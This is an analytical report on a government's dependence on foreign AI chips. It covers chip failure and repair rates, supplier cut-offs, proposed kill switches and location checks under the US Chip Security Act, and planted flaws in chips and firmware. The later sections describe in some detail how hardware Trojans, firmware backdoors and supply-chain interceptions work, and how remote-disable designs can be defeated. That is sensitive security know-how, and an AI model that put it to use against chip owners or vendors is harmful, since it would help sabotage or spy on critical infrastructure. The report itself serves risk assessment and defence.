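The licence expired on 13 August 2020, about fifteen months after the ban. Thompson Hine (2020) reports that the department replaced it with a permanent authorisation only for security research on networks already in operation. Engadget expected owners of phones such as the P30 Pro to miss Android 11 and later updates, while Huawei said existing devices would not be affected. The Nation Thailand's *License allowing some trade with Huawei expires* (2020) warned that rural US telephone networks using Huawei equipment could also run into trouble.

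Washington had a reason to let maintenance continue for a while, since its own citizens used the equipment. A foreign ministry cannot count on Washington having the same reason to help it. Still, the American guidance of May 2026 on chips already in data centres also left servicing unrestricted "until further notice", so a ministry might well continue to get repairs for some months after losing the right to buy new chips.

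### How fast the chips wear out

Suppose the ministry starts with N₀ accelerators and permanently loses a constant fraction of the working ones each year. If λ is the annual loss rate, the number still working after t years is

N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

With λ = 0.09, about 76 per cent still work after three years, so 10,000 chips become about 7,600.

The figure of 0.09 comes from data Meta reported in 2024 on its training of Llama 3. Lockwood reproduces Meta's count of 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory, over 54 days on roughly 16,000 GPUs. Using the full 16,384 GPUs and scaling to a year gives (220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54), or about 0.09 interruptions per GPU per year. But many of the GPUs that caused interruptions work again after a restart.

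Newer data suggest a lower rate. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, about 32 per cent of them caused by faults in the GPUs or their memory. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 0.03 such interruptions per GPU per year. This rate counts some machines several times, because the researchers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers to seven servers. Lablup's smaller cluster of 504 B200s had ten GPU faults with an error code in 55 days, or 0.13 per GPU per year, but the recommended response to each code is a restart or a reset.

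Other sources suggest that chips fail sooner. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a rate of 0.3 because the GPUs in the American supercomputer Titan lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report that its AI clusters have hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month and that many of the failures need repair by the vendor.

| Annual loss rate | Basis | Working after 3 years | Working after 5 years |
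|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | GPU faults in Meta's newer job | 91% | 86% |
| 0.09 | GPU faults in Llama 3 training | 76% | 64% |
| 0.30 | GPU lifetimes in Titan | 41% | 22% |

Much of the disagreement is about repair. If f is the rate at which chips fail and r is the share that the ministry can repair without the vendor, then chips are lost at a rate λ = f(1 − r). With Titan's failure rate of 0.3 and 70 per cent of chips repaired, λ is again 0.09. A cut-off lowers r, perhaps sharply. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training platform with around 2,000 accelerators where the main limit on how quickly servers returned to use was the schedule of the outside company that serviced the accelerators.

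Chips can be repaired without the vendor's help, as they are in China. At least a dozen companies in Shenzhen fix Nvidia chips that American rules ban from the country, and one of them handles up to 500 a month, according to The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reports that a repair costs $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, far less than a new GPU. People in the trade told BNN Bloomberg that a GPU lasts two to five years before needing repair. They mostly see heavily used chips, so their estimate is probably too low for a typical cluster.

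In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe building a cluster of 128 used V100s, a GPU that Nvidia released in 2018, and running it for a year. They stress-tested the chips first, removed the unsuitable ones and provided 10 per cent more GPUs than they needed, to cover failures. At an annual loss rate of 0.3, those spares would run out in about four months, so the team presumably expected far fewer failures. Experience at France's Jean Zay supercomputer also makes 0.3 look too high for competent owners. Its operators use GPUs intensively for five or six years and then move them to lighter work, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

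A constant failure rate λ also does not account for the possibility that chips may fail faster as they age, or that a firmware bug can disable many identical chips at once, even if they showed no problems the month before.

### Spares and stockpiles

Suppose the ministry also stores spare chips equal to a fraction s of its stock, and swaps one in at each failure. The ministry stays at full strength for s/λ years, and then the number of working chips falls as N₀e^(s − λt). At λ = 0.09, spares of 10 per cent last about 13 months and leave 84 per cent of the original number working after three years. To stay at full strength for all three years, the ministry needs spares of 27 per cent.

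Operators with vendor support keep far fewer spares. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use, which would last under seven months at that loss rate. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that large systems need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity, but that margin covers machines briefly out of service for resets and reboots. A ministry without a vendor needs that margin in addition to its spares for permanent losses.

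Storing whole accelerators is a poor use of money, though. If the ministry bought 12,700 chips and switched them all on, it would have more than 10,000 working for over two and a half years, and about 9,700 after three. It would also have the extra computing in the meantime, provided it could power and cool them. Stored chips also lose value. The V100 cost $10,000 at launch and about $60 second-hand in March 2026. It would be better to store spare drives, cables, network cards and power supplies, which cost less and can also stop a server when they fail.

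The second-hand market is a kind of stockpile, and a vendor can do little to shut it down. Cao and colleagues bought every part of their cluster used, including the motherboards, for about $32,000 in 2024.

### Falling behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated in October 2026 in *AI chips* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the world's total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so 2.5 is a fairly cautious figure for the stock's growth.

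The ministry's share of world compute, as a fraction of its share on the day of the cut-off, is then e^(−λt) ÷ 2.5^t. With λ = 0.09, it falls to 37 per cent of its starting value after one year and to about 5 per cent after three. If no chip ever failed, it would still fall to 40 per cent and 6 per cent. The share halves in about eight months, whereas breakdown alone would take nearly eight years to halve the ministry's compute.

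Stockpiling cannot make up for this, because the ministry would have to start with about twenty times as many chips as it needed to be able to keep its share for three years.

How much this matters depends on what the chips are for. A laboratory that trains models to compete with the leaders is in trouble within a year. A ministry that translates documents or searches records needs only enough compute for that job, whatever the rest of the world installs. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, many national strategies leave unresolved which uses need frontier AI and which need only "good enough" AI. Old chips can still do a good deal. The second-hand V100s ran LLaMA-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, but they used much more energy per unit of text than current chips, so they made financial sense only where electricity was cheap.

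The formula also attributes losses to the cut-off that would have happened anyway. A ministry that buys new machines every five years falls behind between purchases even when its vendor cooperates fully. The harm from a cut-off begins when the ministry would have bought again and can't.

### Buying from a second power

The ministry would need about 900 replacements in the first year to keep 10,000 chips working at λ = 0.09, but the equivalent of more than 16,000 new chips to keep its share of world compute. Only another supplier of new chips could meet the larger need, and AMD would not protect against a cut-off by Washington because it is American too. In practice, a buyer that wants large numbers of accelerators from outside American control has to look to China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists this kind of hedging, using AI capabilities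 from several countries, as one of its four strategies for middle powers.

Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance (an invented figure) of cutting the ministry off over some period. With one supplier, that is the ministry's chance of losing its whole supply. With two that act independently, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent, although the chance of losing at least one rises to 19 per cent. If the ministry had split its stock evenly and one supplier left, it would still have 88 per cent of its chips after three years, as long as the other supplier kept replacing its own chips when they failed. More importantly, it could spend its next budget with the remaining supplier.

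By the same arithmetic, a second supplier raises the ministry's risk of a planted flaw. If each supplier's chips have a 10 per cent chance of containing one, buying from both raises the chance that at least one kind is flawed from 10 to 19 per cent. If both kinds handle the same secrets, a flaw in either is enough for espionage. The ministry can limit this risk by keeping its most sensitive work on one kind of chip, but that work then depends on a single supplier again. A second supplier does help against sabotage, because a flaw in one design should not stop chips of the other.

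The assumption of independence is doubtful. American terms for access to chips can include limits on technology cooperation with China, as they did for the United Arab Emirates. A ministry that buys from Huawei to protect itself against an American cut-off may therefore make that cut-off more likely.

Two vendors also mean two sets of software. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) recommends portability, meaning that a buyer can move its programs and models to other systems without rebuilding them. Portability doesn't change the loss rate, but it affects how soon replacement chips become useful. If rewriting programs takes six months, the ministry's share of world compute falls by more than a third before the new machines do any work. The ministry can do most of this rewriting while it still has its old vendor, and the work costs much less than a second cluster.

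### Making the chips at home

China has gone further than any other country in replacing American accelerators, but its results differ greatly between the two tests. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in the first quarter of 2024 equalled about 45,000 H100s in computing power. By the end of that year, Nvidia had sold the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s in the models it made for the Chinese market (the A800, H800 and H20). At a loss rate of 9% a year, about 27,000 of those would fail in a year. So one quarter of Huawei's production, early in its programme, could replace more than a year of breakdowns. These estimates are rough and leave out smuggled chips, but the margin is wide.

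Keeping up would be harder. In that same quarter, Nvidia sold about 550,000 H100s and H200s worldwide, twelve times Huawei's output. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. About 10 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72 per cent is in the United States.

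Few other countries could get even this far. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can be self-sufficient in every layer of AI. Their institutions take money from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which would lose business if governments thought otherwise, but the Chinese figures support their conclusion.

Making chips domestically also requires foreign machines. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* describes how Chinese buyers stocked up on ASML's lithography machines after the United States pressed the Netherlands to restrict their sale to China. Dutch licences let shipments continue until January 2024, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. A stockpile of these machines is more valuable than a stockpile of accelerators because it can keep producing new chips. But ASML sends its own engineers to work alongside the machines, and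 some of the necessary skills come only from experience, so China's chip factories depend on a foreign supplier's help much as the ministry's data centre does.

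## Remote disabling and location checks in the chip

If a vendor leaves, a ministry can expect its chips to run until they break, unless someone designed them to stop sooner. A vendor could build in a command that disables the chip, a licence that the owner must keep renewing, or a limiter that slows certain kinds of work. American legislators have considered such controls since 2025. The measure now before Congress is milder, since it would mainly require a way to check where exported chips are. However, a location check can share most of its parts with a disabling mechanism.

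### Commands, licences and limiters

To be able to disable chips remotely, the vendor stores a public key in each chip at the factory and keeps the matching private key. To disable a chip, the vendor signs a message containing that chip's serial number and sends it over the network. If the signature and serial number are correct, the chip stops computing. If the vendor wants to be able to turn the chip back on, each message must also contain a counter value higher than the last one. The chip stores the last value in memory that survives a power cut. Without the counter, an owner could record one "enable" message and replay it after every "disable".

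The ministry can defeat this design by disconnecting its machines from outside networks before a dispute, so that no disabling command arrives and the chips keep running. The laboratory that rents computing abroad cannot do this, because the operator of the machines controls the network. The worst failure is theft of the signing key, since the thief could disable every chip that accepts commands signed with it.

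A chip with a renewable licence stops by default unless a message arrives. The chip generates a random number, the vendor signs it along with an allowance (say, 90 days of use), and the chip runs until the allowance is used up. The chip needs a secure clock or counter to measure the allowance. A clock needs a battery, and an owner may try to stop it or set it back. A counter of processor cycles needs no battery, but it measures use rather than dates, so an idle chip keeps its licence indefinitely. An owner might also try to cut the licence check out of the circuit, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of separate checks across each chip.

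Suppose the ministry's chips have 90-day licences whose expiry dates are spread evenly. A vendor that refused every renewal would stop half of the chips in about 45 days and all of them in 90. Hardware failures, at 9 per cent a year, would stop only about 2 per cent in 90 days. Disconnecting the machines no longer helps, because it also prevents renewal.

The licence also means that a fault at the vendor could stop chips by accident. If the ministry renews every 30 days, a 90-day licence can survive a 60-day outage at the vendor. A one-week licence would let the vendor disable chips much sooner, but an outage over a long weekend could then be enough to stop them.

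A workload limiter restricts a chip when it recognises forbidden work, without needing a message. Nvidia sold graphics cards with one in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up cards meant for gamers. The GeForce RTX 3060's driver detected features of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half. The driver, chip and firmware checked one another to prevent owners from installing modified software. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. Miners later found ways to recover about 70 per cent of full speed on other limited cards, and in May 2022 a mining program restored full speed.

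Ethereum mining was easy to detect because it repeated one published calculation with a distinctive pattern of memory use. AI training shares most of its arithmetic with scientific computing and with running finished models, so a limiter would miss some training jobs or slow down permitted work. Nvidia had also announced the mining limit before the card went on sale, so buyers knew about it.

### Location from signal delay

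A chip cannot answer a message before the message reaches it. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if a reply takes t milliseconds to come back, the chip is at most this far from the server:

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a private key stored inside it, and the server checks the signature and how long the reply took. A round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and the signature ties the answer to one chip.

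The 1,000 km limit applies if the signal travels by fibre. Radio signals travel at almost 300 km per millisecond, so if an opponent could build a fast radio link, a 10 ms reply would show only that the chip is within 1,500 km. With a server in Singapore, either limit is enough to show that a chip is not on the Chinese mainland or on Hainan, the large Chinese island almost 2,000 km away. A 10 ms reply to a server in Hanoi cannot show this, because the Chinese border is less than 150 km from the city. The reply would have to arrive in under 1.5 ms, and the chip may need longer than that just to sign it.

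A long delay is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can also cause it. Owners can easily add delay to make a chip appear farther away than it is, but they cannot remove delay to make it appear nearer. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

A short delay proves only that the chip's key is nearby. Someone who managed to copy the key could leave it in a cheap computer next to the server and ship the chip elsewhere. The delay also doesn't show who is using the chip. An accelerator in Malaysia passes the test even when a Chinese company is renting it, a gap that Washington's November rule on rented chips is meant to close.

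A missing response to a location check is also hard to interpret, because a broken chip stops responding. An inspector would have to see the broken chips to know that nobody had sold them.

A chip that only reports its location keeps computing even if it fails the check. For a failed check to disable it, the chip must also contain a rule that it stops without a recent confirmation, which is a renewable licence with location as its condition. If the firmware already handles the keys and signed messages, a vendor could probably add a crude version of that rule in an update. Location reports alone also give a foreign government some leverage. It can see roughly how many accelerators the ministry has and when they are offline, and it could use a failed check as grounds for refusing the next shipment.

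### The H20 dispute

In early May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he was planning a bill directing regulators to write rules for checking that chips were where their export licences allowed and for preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. He said the tracking technology was readily available and much of it was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. Blocking unlicensed chips would be more complex, according to the part of the interview reposted on the forum SemiWiki. The Chip Security Act, which Foster and seven colleagues introduced in the House on 15 May, concentrated on location (Reuters, 2025).

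The US government stopped H20 sales to China in April and agreed in July to let them resume. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia. The regulator, citing unnamed American AI experts, said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, according to Fortune (2025). It also pointed to the American call for tracking requirements.

Nvidia replied within days in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denying that its chips contained any of the three and arguing that nobody should add them. It cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with a built-in government backdoor, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

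Despite the denial, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 in August, and Nvidia told suppliers to pause work on it. In September, the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

China published no evidence that the H20 had a remote off switch, and it had another reason to object to the chip, because refusing it left more of the market to Huawei. The dispute is therefore poor evidence about what is inside the chip. It does suggest that a proposed law can damage trust before it passes, although it is hard to tell how much of the lost business came from distrust and how much from industrial policy.

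### Fleet Intelligence and Foster's account

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for data centre owners, and repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, is free. According to Nvidia, a small program on each server collects readings such as temperature, power use and errors, and streams them to Nvidia's cloud service, where the owner can view them on a dashboard. The program can read the machine's state but not change it. Nvidia has published the program's source code, so owners can check what it sends.

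Fleet Intelligence also runs attestation daily or on demand, and an Nvidia service compares the results with expected values. This works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

Nvidia told Reuters in December 2025 that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. This is consistent with the claim that the chips have no hardware tracking, because software can report a location without a dedicated circuit. But the software is optional, so a smuggler can decline to install it. The ministry also can't learn anything about the underlying firmware from the open source code.

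Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November 2026, that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the location requirements in the Chip Security Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He recalled them saying "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

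Foster is a cosponsor of the act and the only source for the conversation, but the technical claim has other support. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already run on H100s. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The industry's better argument is that nobody has run such checks worldwide on chips whose owners want to evade them.

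### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. On 28 June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The revised text would require exported AI data-centre chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The Commerce Department would have to report on the options within 210 days, propose rules within 270 and require the mechanism within a year.

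Despite its name, the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. The June text allows:

- "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another body that Commerce considers reliable
- "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server", which is the delay measurement described above
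- other methods that Commerce finds good enough.

Commerce could require different methods for different regions and companies. Each would have a drawback for the ministry. Audits would bring inspectors into its building, and pings need a connection that an air-gapped site does not have. Statements suit an American cloud company best, because under the text the American company making them is expected to keep continuous control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Like the November rule, the act could make it easier for a foreign government to rent from an American operator than to run its own machines.

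The text is more carefully worded on switches than China's complaint suggests. It states that it does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip work only in certain places). Nor does it direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. But it does not expressly forbid Commerce from requiring a switch. Within two years, Commerce would also have to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and it could later require improved mechanisms. A court might well conclude that Congress meant to exclude switches, but a foreign buyer cannot be sure of that.

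The requirement would apply when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would mostly not cover the machines the ministry has already installed. However, Commerce could verify the location and ownership of chips already abroad and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it.

Some supporters think the act is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits need not be random, which gives smugglers time to prepare. The original bill of May 2025 would have required the mechanisms within 180 days, and Rehman estimates that the improved mechanisms might now take about four years. The wording softened again between March and June. Under the committee's version, the final rule "includes" a duty to report failed checks, while under the June version it "may include" one.

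The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Negotiators then worked on a text for both chambers. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, approved adding three chip bills, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes his approval as the last one needed. A senior House Republican released the negotiated text on 8 December. It runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

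Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish report, lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip export bills included in the US defence bill. Negotiators may have changed the Act's June wording. On 9 December the defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee and still needed final votes in both chambers. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip provisions are likely to survive in some form.

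Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027. He told MIT Technology Review that it would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check for a valid licence before a chip could connect. That would revive his 2025 idea of blocking unlicensed chips. Depending on how regulators wrote the rules, it could amount to the renewable licence that buyers fear.

### Smuggling and trust

The first argument for location checks is that chips are being smuggled. The Justice Department has charged people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling*. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such smuggling. According to an account that Techkoll cites, Nvidia was calling the diversion "insignificant"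 by October 2026, and Huang, who resigned in November, has since told Congress that some of the company's chips did reach China.

Without location checks, a chip that has left its approved country can be hard to find, because the exporter's paperwork still looks correct. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, concluded in September 2026 that pings would be the most cost-effective method. Honest buyers might gain too. The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggested that better detection of smuggling could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. A ministry in Thailand or Malaysia that now needs an American licence might value easier access to chips more than the privacy it would give up.

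Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure applies fully to disabling commands and licences, because one stolen key or bad update could stop machines in hospitals and power companies. It applies much less to pings, because a stolen ping key lets somebody fake a location but not stop a chip. However, the location software would also be another program connected to an outside server, and a flaw in it could let an attacker into the machine. The June text partly addresses this risk by requiring Commerce to study whether improved mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

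The loss of trust abroad is harder to limit, because buyers judge a mechanism by what it could become. Huang apparently told Congress that China should have access to older chips so that it would remain dependent on American infrastructure. Given that remark and Foster's plan for operating licences, a foreign official has reason to wonder whether a location check will later be expanded into a licence requirement.

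Supporters reply that buyers have few alternatives, and for now that is true of those who need large numbers of the best chips. But a ministry that only needs to translate documents could manage with weaker chips, so an American vendor risks losing that ministry's next purchase.

### What evidence could satisfy a buyer

Nvidia's denial does not settle whether its chips contain a remote kill switch. Nvidia would lose many foreign customers if a switch were discovered, which gives it good reason not to build one but equally good reason to deny having built one. The ministry's own tests would work better against some switch designs than others.

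| Test | What it would expose | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run chips without a network for a year | A licence that lasts less than a year | A longer licence, or a command that nobody has sent |
| Record everything the machines send out | Location reports and requests for renewal | A switch that only receives messages |
| Compare speeds across the ministry's real work | A limiter on that work | A limiter on work the ministry has not tried |
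| Read the firmware's source code and confirm that the chip loads that version | A switch in the firmware | A switch in the circuits, or in a later update |

Trial and error will not find a hidden command. If a chip responds only to a secret 128-bit number, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need around 10²² years to try them all. Testing a sample of chips doesn't help either, because a command can be limited to chips with particular serial numbers. Finding the circuit itself means inspecting the hardware, which has the same difficulties as looking for any other hardware Trojan.

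The vendor could offer better evidence than a denial. It could let specialists chosen by the buyer read the firmware source code, build the firmware themselves and check that the result matches what the chip loads. It could also sell chips that accept new firmware only if both the vendor and the owner approve it, so it could not add a kill switch in a later update without the buyer's consent. Neither step would rule out a kill switch in the circuits, but together they would leave the vendor far fewer places to put one.

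Until a vendor offers this, the ministry can protect itself better by isolating its chips than by seeking proof. If the chips have run for a year with no outside connection, they probably do not depend on a short licence, and a command has no obvious way in as long as the machines stay disconnected and staff examine every update. Isolation does delay security patches, and if the Chip Security Act passes, auditors will probably need to visit.

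## Flaws planted in chips and firmware, and how they are looked for

Disconnecting the ministry's machines blocks commands from the vendor, but some planted flaws need no outside connection. A hidden circuit might react to a certain pattern of data, which could arrive in a document the ministry wants to translate. Other flaws act all the time, for example by making encryption keys easy to guess. To find either kind, the ministry has to examine the hardware and firmware. What it should examine depends on who could have planted the flaw, and when.

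### Where someone could plant a flaw

| Point of insertion | Who could act | Machines affected | Deniability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design files | The vendor's engineers, or companies that license circuit blocks or design software to the vendor | Every chip of that design | High, because it can pass for a design error |
| Fabrication | Factory staff, or someone who alters the files on their way to the factory | Every chip printed from an altered mask, or a few batches if only the processing changes | Medium, because the chip no longer matches the vendor's design but many people had access |
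| Firmware at delivery | The vendor, or a thief who has its signing key | Every machine with that version | High, because it can pass for a programming error |
| Server management controller | The server maker, or the company that writes the controller's software | Every server with that software, sometimes across several brands | High, for the same reason |
| Shipment | A carrier, a customs service or an intelligence agency | One consignment | Low for an added part, although its owner may be hard to identify |
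| Later updates | The vendor, or a government that can compel it | Anything from one buyer's machines to all of them | Medium, because the signature shows who approved the update but not why it has a flaw |

A mask is the stencil a factory uses to print circuit patterns onto silicon. A server management controller is a small separate computer on a server's main board that lets administrators restart the server or reinstall its software remotely.

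A flaw in the design or the masks affects the most machines, but these may include machines in the attacker's own country. American companies and government departments use the same Nvidia chips as the ministry, so an American agency that planted a Trojan in all of them would be relying on no rival ever learning how to trigger it. Tampering with a shipment or an update avoids this problem because the attacker can choose the target. A vendor can sign a special version of its firmware for one customer, who would notice only by comparing its copy with other customers' copies.

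Planting a flaw in a chip requires few people, even at a factory. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one employee with access to the design files could swap a few circuits for others from the same catalogue. The factory would then make the altered chip by its normal procedures.

### Trigger and payload

Many hardware Trojans have a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which is the harmful change that follows. A more elaborate trigger is less likely to go off during testing, but it usually needs more circuitry, which makes it easier to find by inspecting the chip. Two academic demonstrations avoided this trade-off in different ways.

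Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, described a planted flaw that needs no trigger. Factories add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each transistor conducts. The researchers showed that changing the dopants in a few places could fix a circuit's output at one value, whatever its input, without altering the wiring or the visible shapes on the chip.

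The main example was a design study of a Trojan in the random-number generator of Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use this generator to make encryption keys. It holds 256 random bits in two 128-bit registers. The Trojan fixes all of one register and 96 bits of the other, so each output depends on only 32 random bits. The output still passes a standard set of statistical tests for randomness, and the altered circuit passes the generator's built-in self-test.

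Someone who knows the fixed bits has to try only about 4.3 billion (2³²) possibilities. At a billion a second, that takes about four seconds, whereas a full 128-bit key would take far too long to guess. This payload can stay on permanently because nobody can see the harm by using the chip.

The researchers thought an attacker's main practical obstacle would probably be understanding the design and learning how the vendor tests it. An engineer at the vendor already knows both, but someone at the factory has to work out which circuits matter from a map of the shapes on the chip.

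In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) built a Trojan with a very small trigger and had it made in real chips. The trigger uses a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. A little charge flows into the capacitor each time a particular wire in the processor switches, but it constantly leaks away. Ordinary programs switch the wire too rarely to fill the capacitor, while an attacker's program switches it fast enough to do so. Once the capacitor is full, the payload changes the bit that records whether a program has full control of the machine.

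The Trojan worked in all ten chips the team tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. On average, the wire had to switch between 7 and 14 times to set it off, depending on the type of trigger and the speed of switching. Five ordinary test programs, chosen to exercise different parts of the processor, never set it off. The processor was a simple open-source design. The researchers expected a similar Trojan to be harder to detect in a complex commercial processor, but also harder to control, because such processors have several copies of many parts.

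An attacker has to run a program on the machine to use A2, so it is more dangerous in a cloud where strangers share servers than in the ministry's building, where only its staff run programs. The weakened random-number generator would harm both the ministry and the laboratory, because an eavesdropper could exploit it without access to the machine.

### Sabotage on the record

The best-documented case of a supplier sabotaging its customers' equipment is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company and rigged its machines so that the two agencies could read customers' messages. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) reports that more than 120 countries bought the equipment, although the Soviet Union and China never did. The BND left in 1993, and the CIA dissolved the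 company in 2018.

The operation continued despite suspicion. Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, for espionage in 1992 and held him for almost a year, but the company stayed in business for another quarter of a century.

A planted flaw can expose a buyer to governments that had no part in planting it. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates and summarises a parliamentary inquiry, Swiss intelligence found out about the company's weak machines in 1993 and collected technical details so that it could break the encryption too. Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and France exchanged the weakened methods with Germany in a secret alliance.

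The inquiry concluded that Crypto AG had never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the devices and influence their design. It argued that such access was possible only with suppliers that develop and manufacture in Switzerland. But another Swiss company, which the broadcaster SRF later identified as Omnisec, did sell insecure equipment to Swiss federal agencies. Officials discovered this some time between 2002 and 2008 and fixed the weakness. The two cases are better evidence for inspection than for buying from domestic companies. They also show that a supplier can sell sound machines to one customer and weak ones to another, so finding no flaws in another customer's machines is only weak evidence that the ministry's own are sound.

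A government can also sabotage equipment without the supplier's help. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets, according to its internal article *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), which later became public. Employees opened the packages, installed devices called beacon implants and sent the equipment on. The article describes such operations as "some of the most productive" for the unit that ran them. One implant first contacted the agency after several months and gave it a way to survey the target's network. An internal briefing by the NSA (2013) describes a similar interception overseas, after the agency discovered plans for a classified internet telephone network.

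These records, which concern encryption machines and network equipment, show that intelligence services will tamper with hardware when they get the chance, and that the owners may not notice for months or decades. None of them shows that a service has altered the circuits of a chip.

### Flaws that look accidental

A supplier that wants access to a buyer's machines may not need to plant anything, because complex products contain serious mistakes. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, software that the American company AMI writes for server management controllers. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, lets a remote attacker bypass the login. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* lists its severity as 10.0, the maximum, and explains that the controller runs outside the main operating system's control but has full access to the server's resources. An attacker who takes over the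 controller could switch the server off or install different software.

On 25 June 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records. It was the first flaw in a server management controller on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. There is no public evidence that AMI introduced it deliberately. An owner can reduce the danger by putting the controllers on a separate network that outsiders cannot reach.

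The other flaw was in AMD processors, which many AI servers use alongside their accelerators. Processors run microcode, a layer of internal instructions that the vendor can patch after sale, and should accept only patches the vendor has signed. Google researchers found that they could forge AMD's signature. In a demonstration posted to the oss-sec mailing list, their patch made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. This is a cruder version of the dopant attack Becker and colleagues proposed, but it needs no access to the factory.

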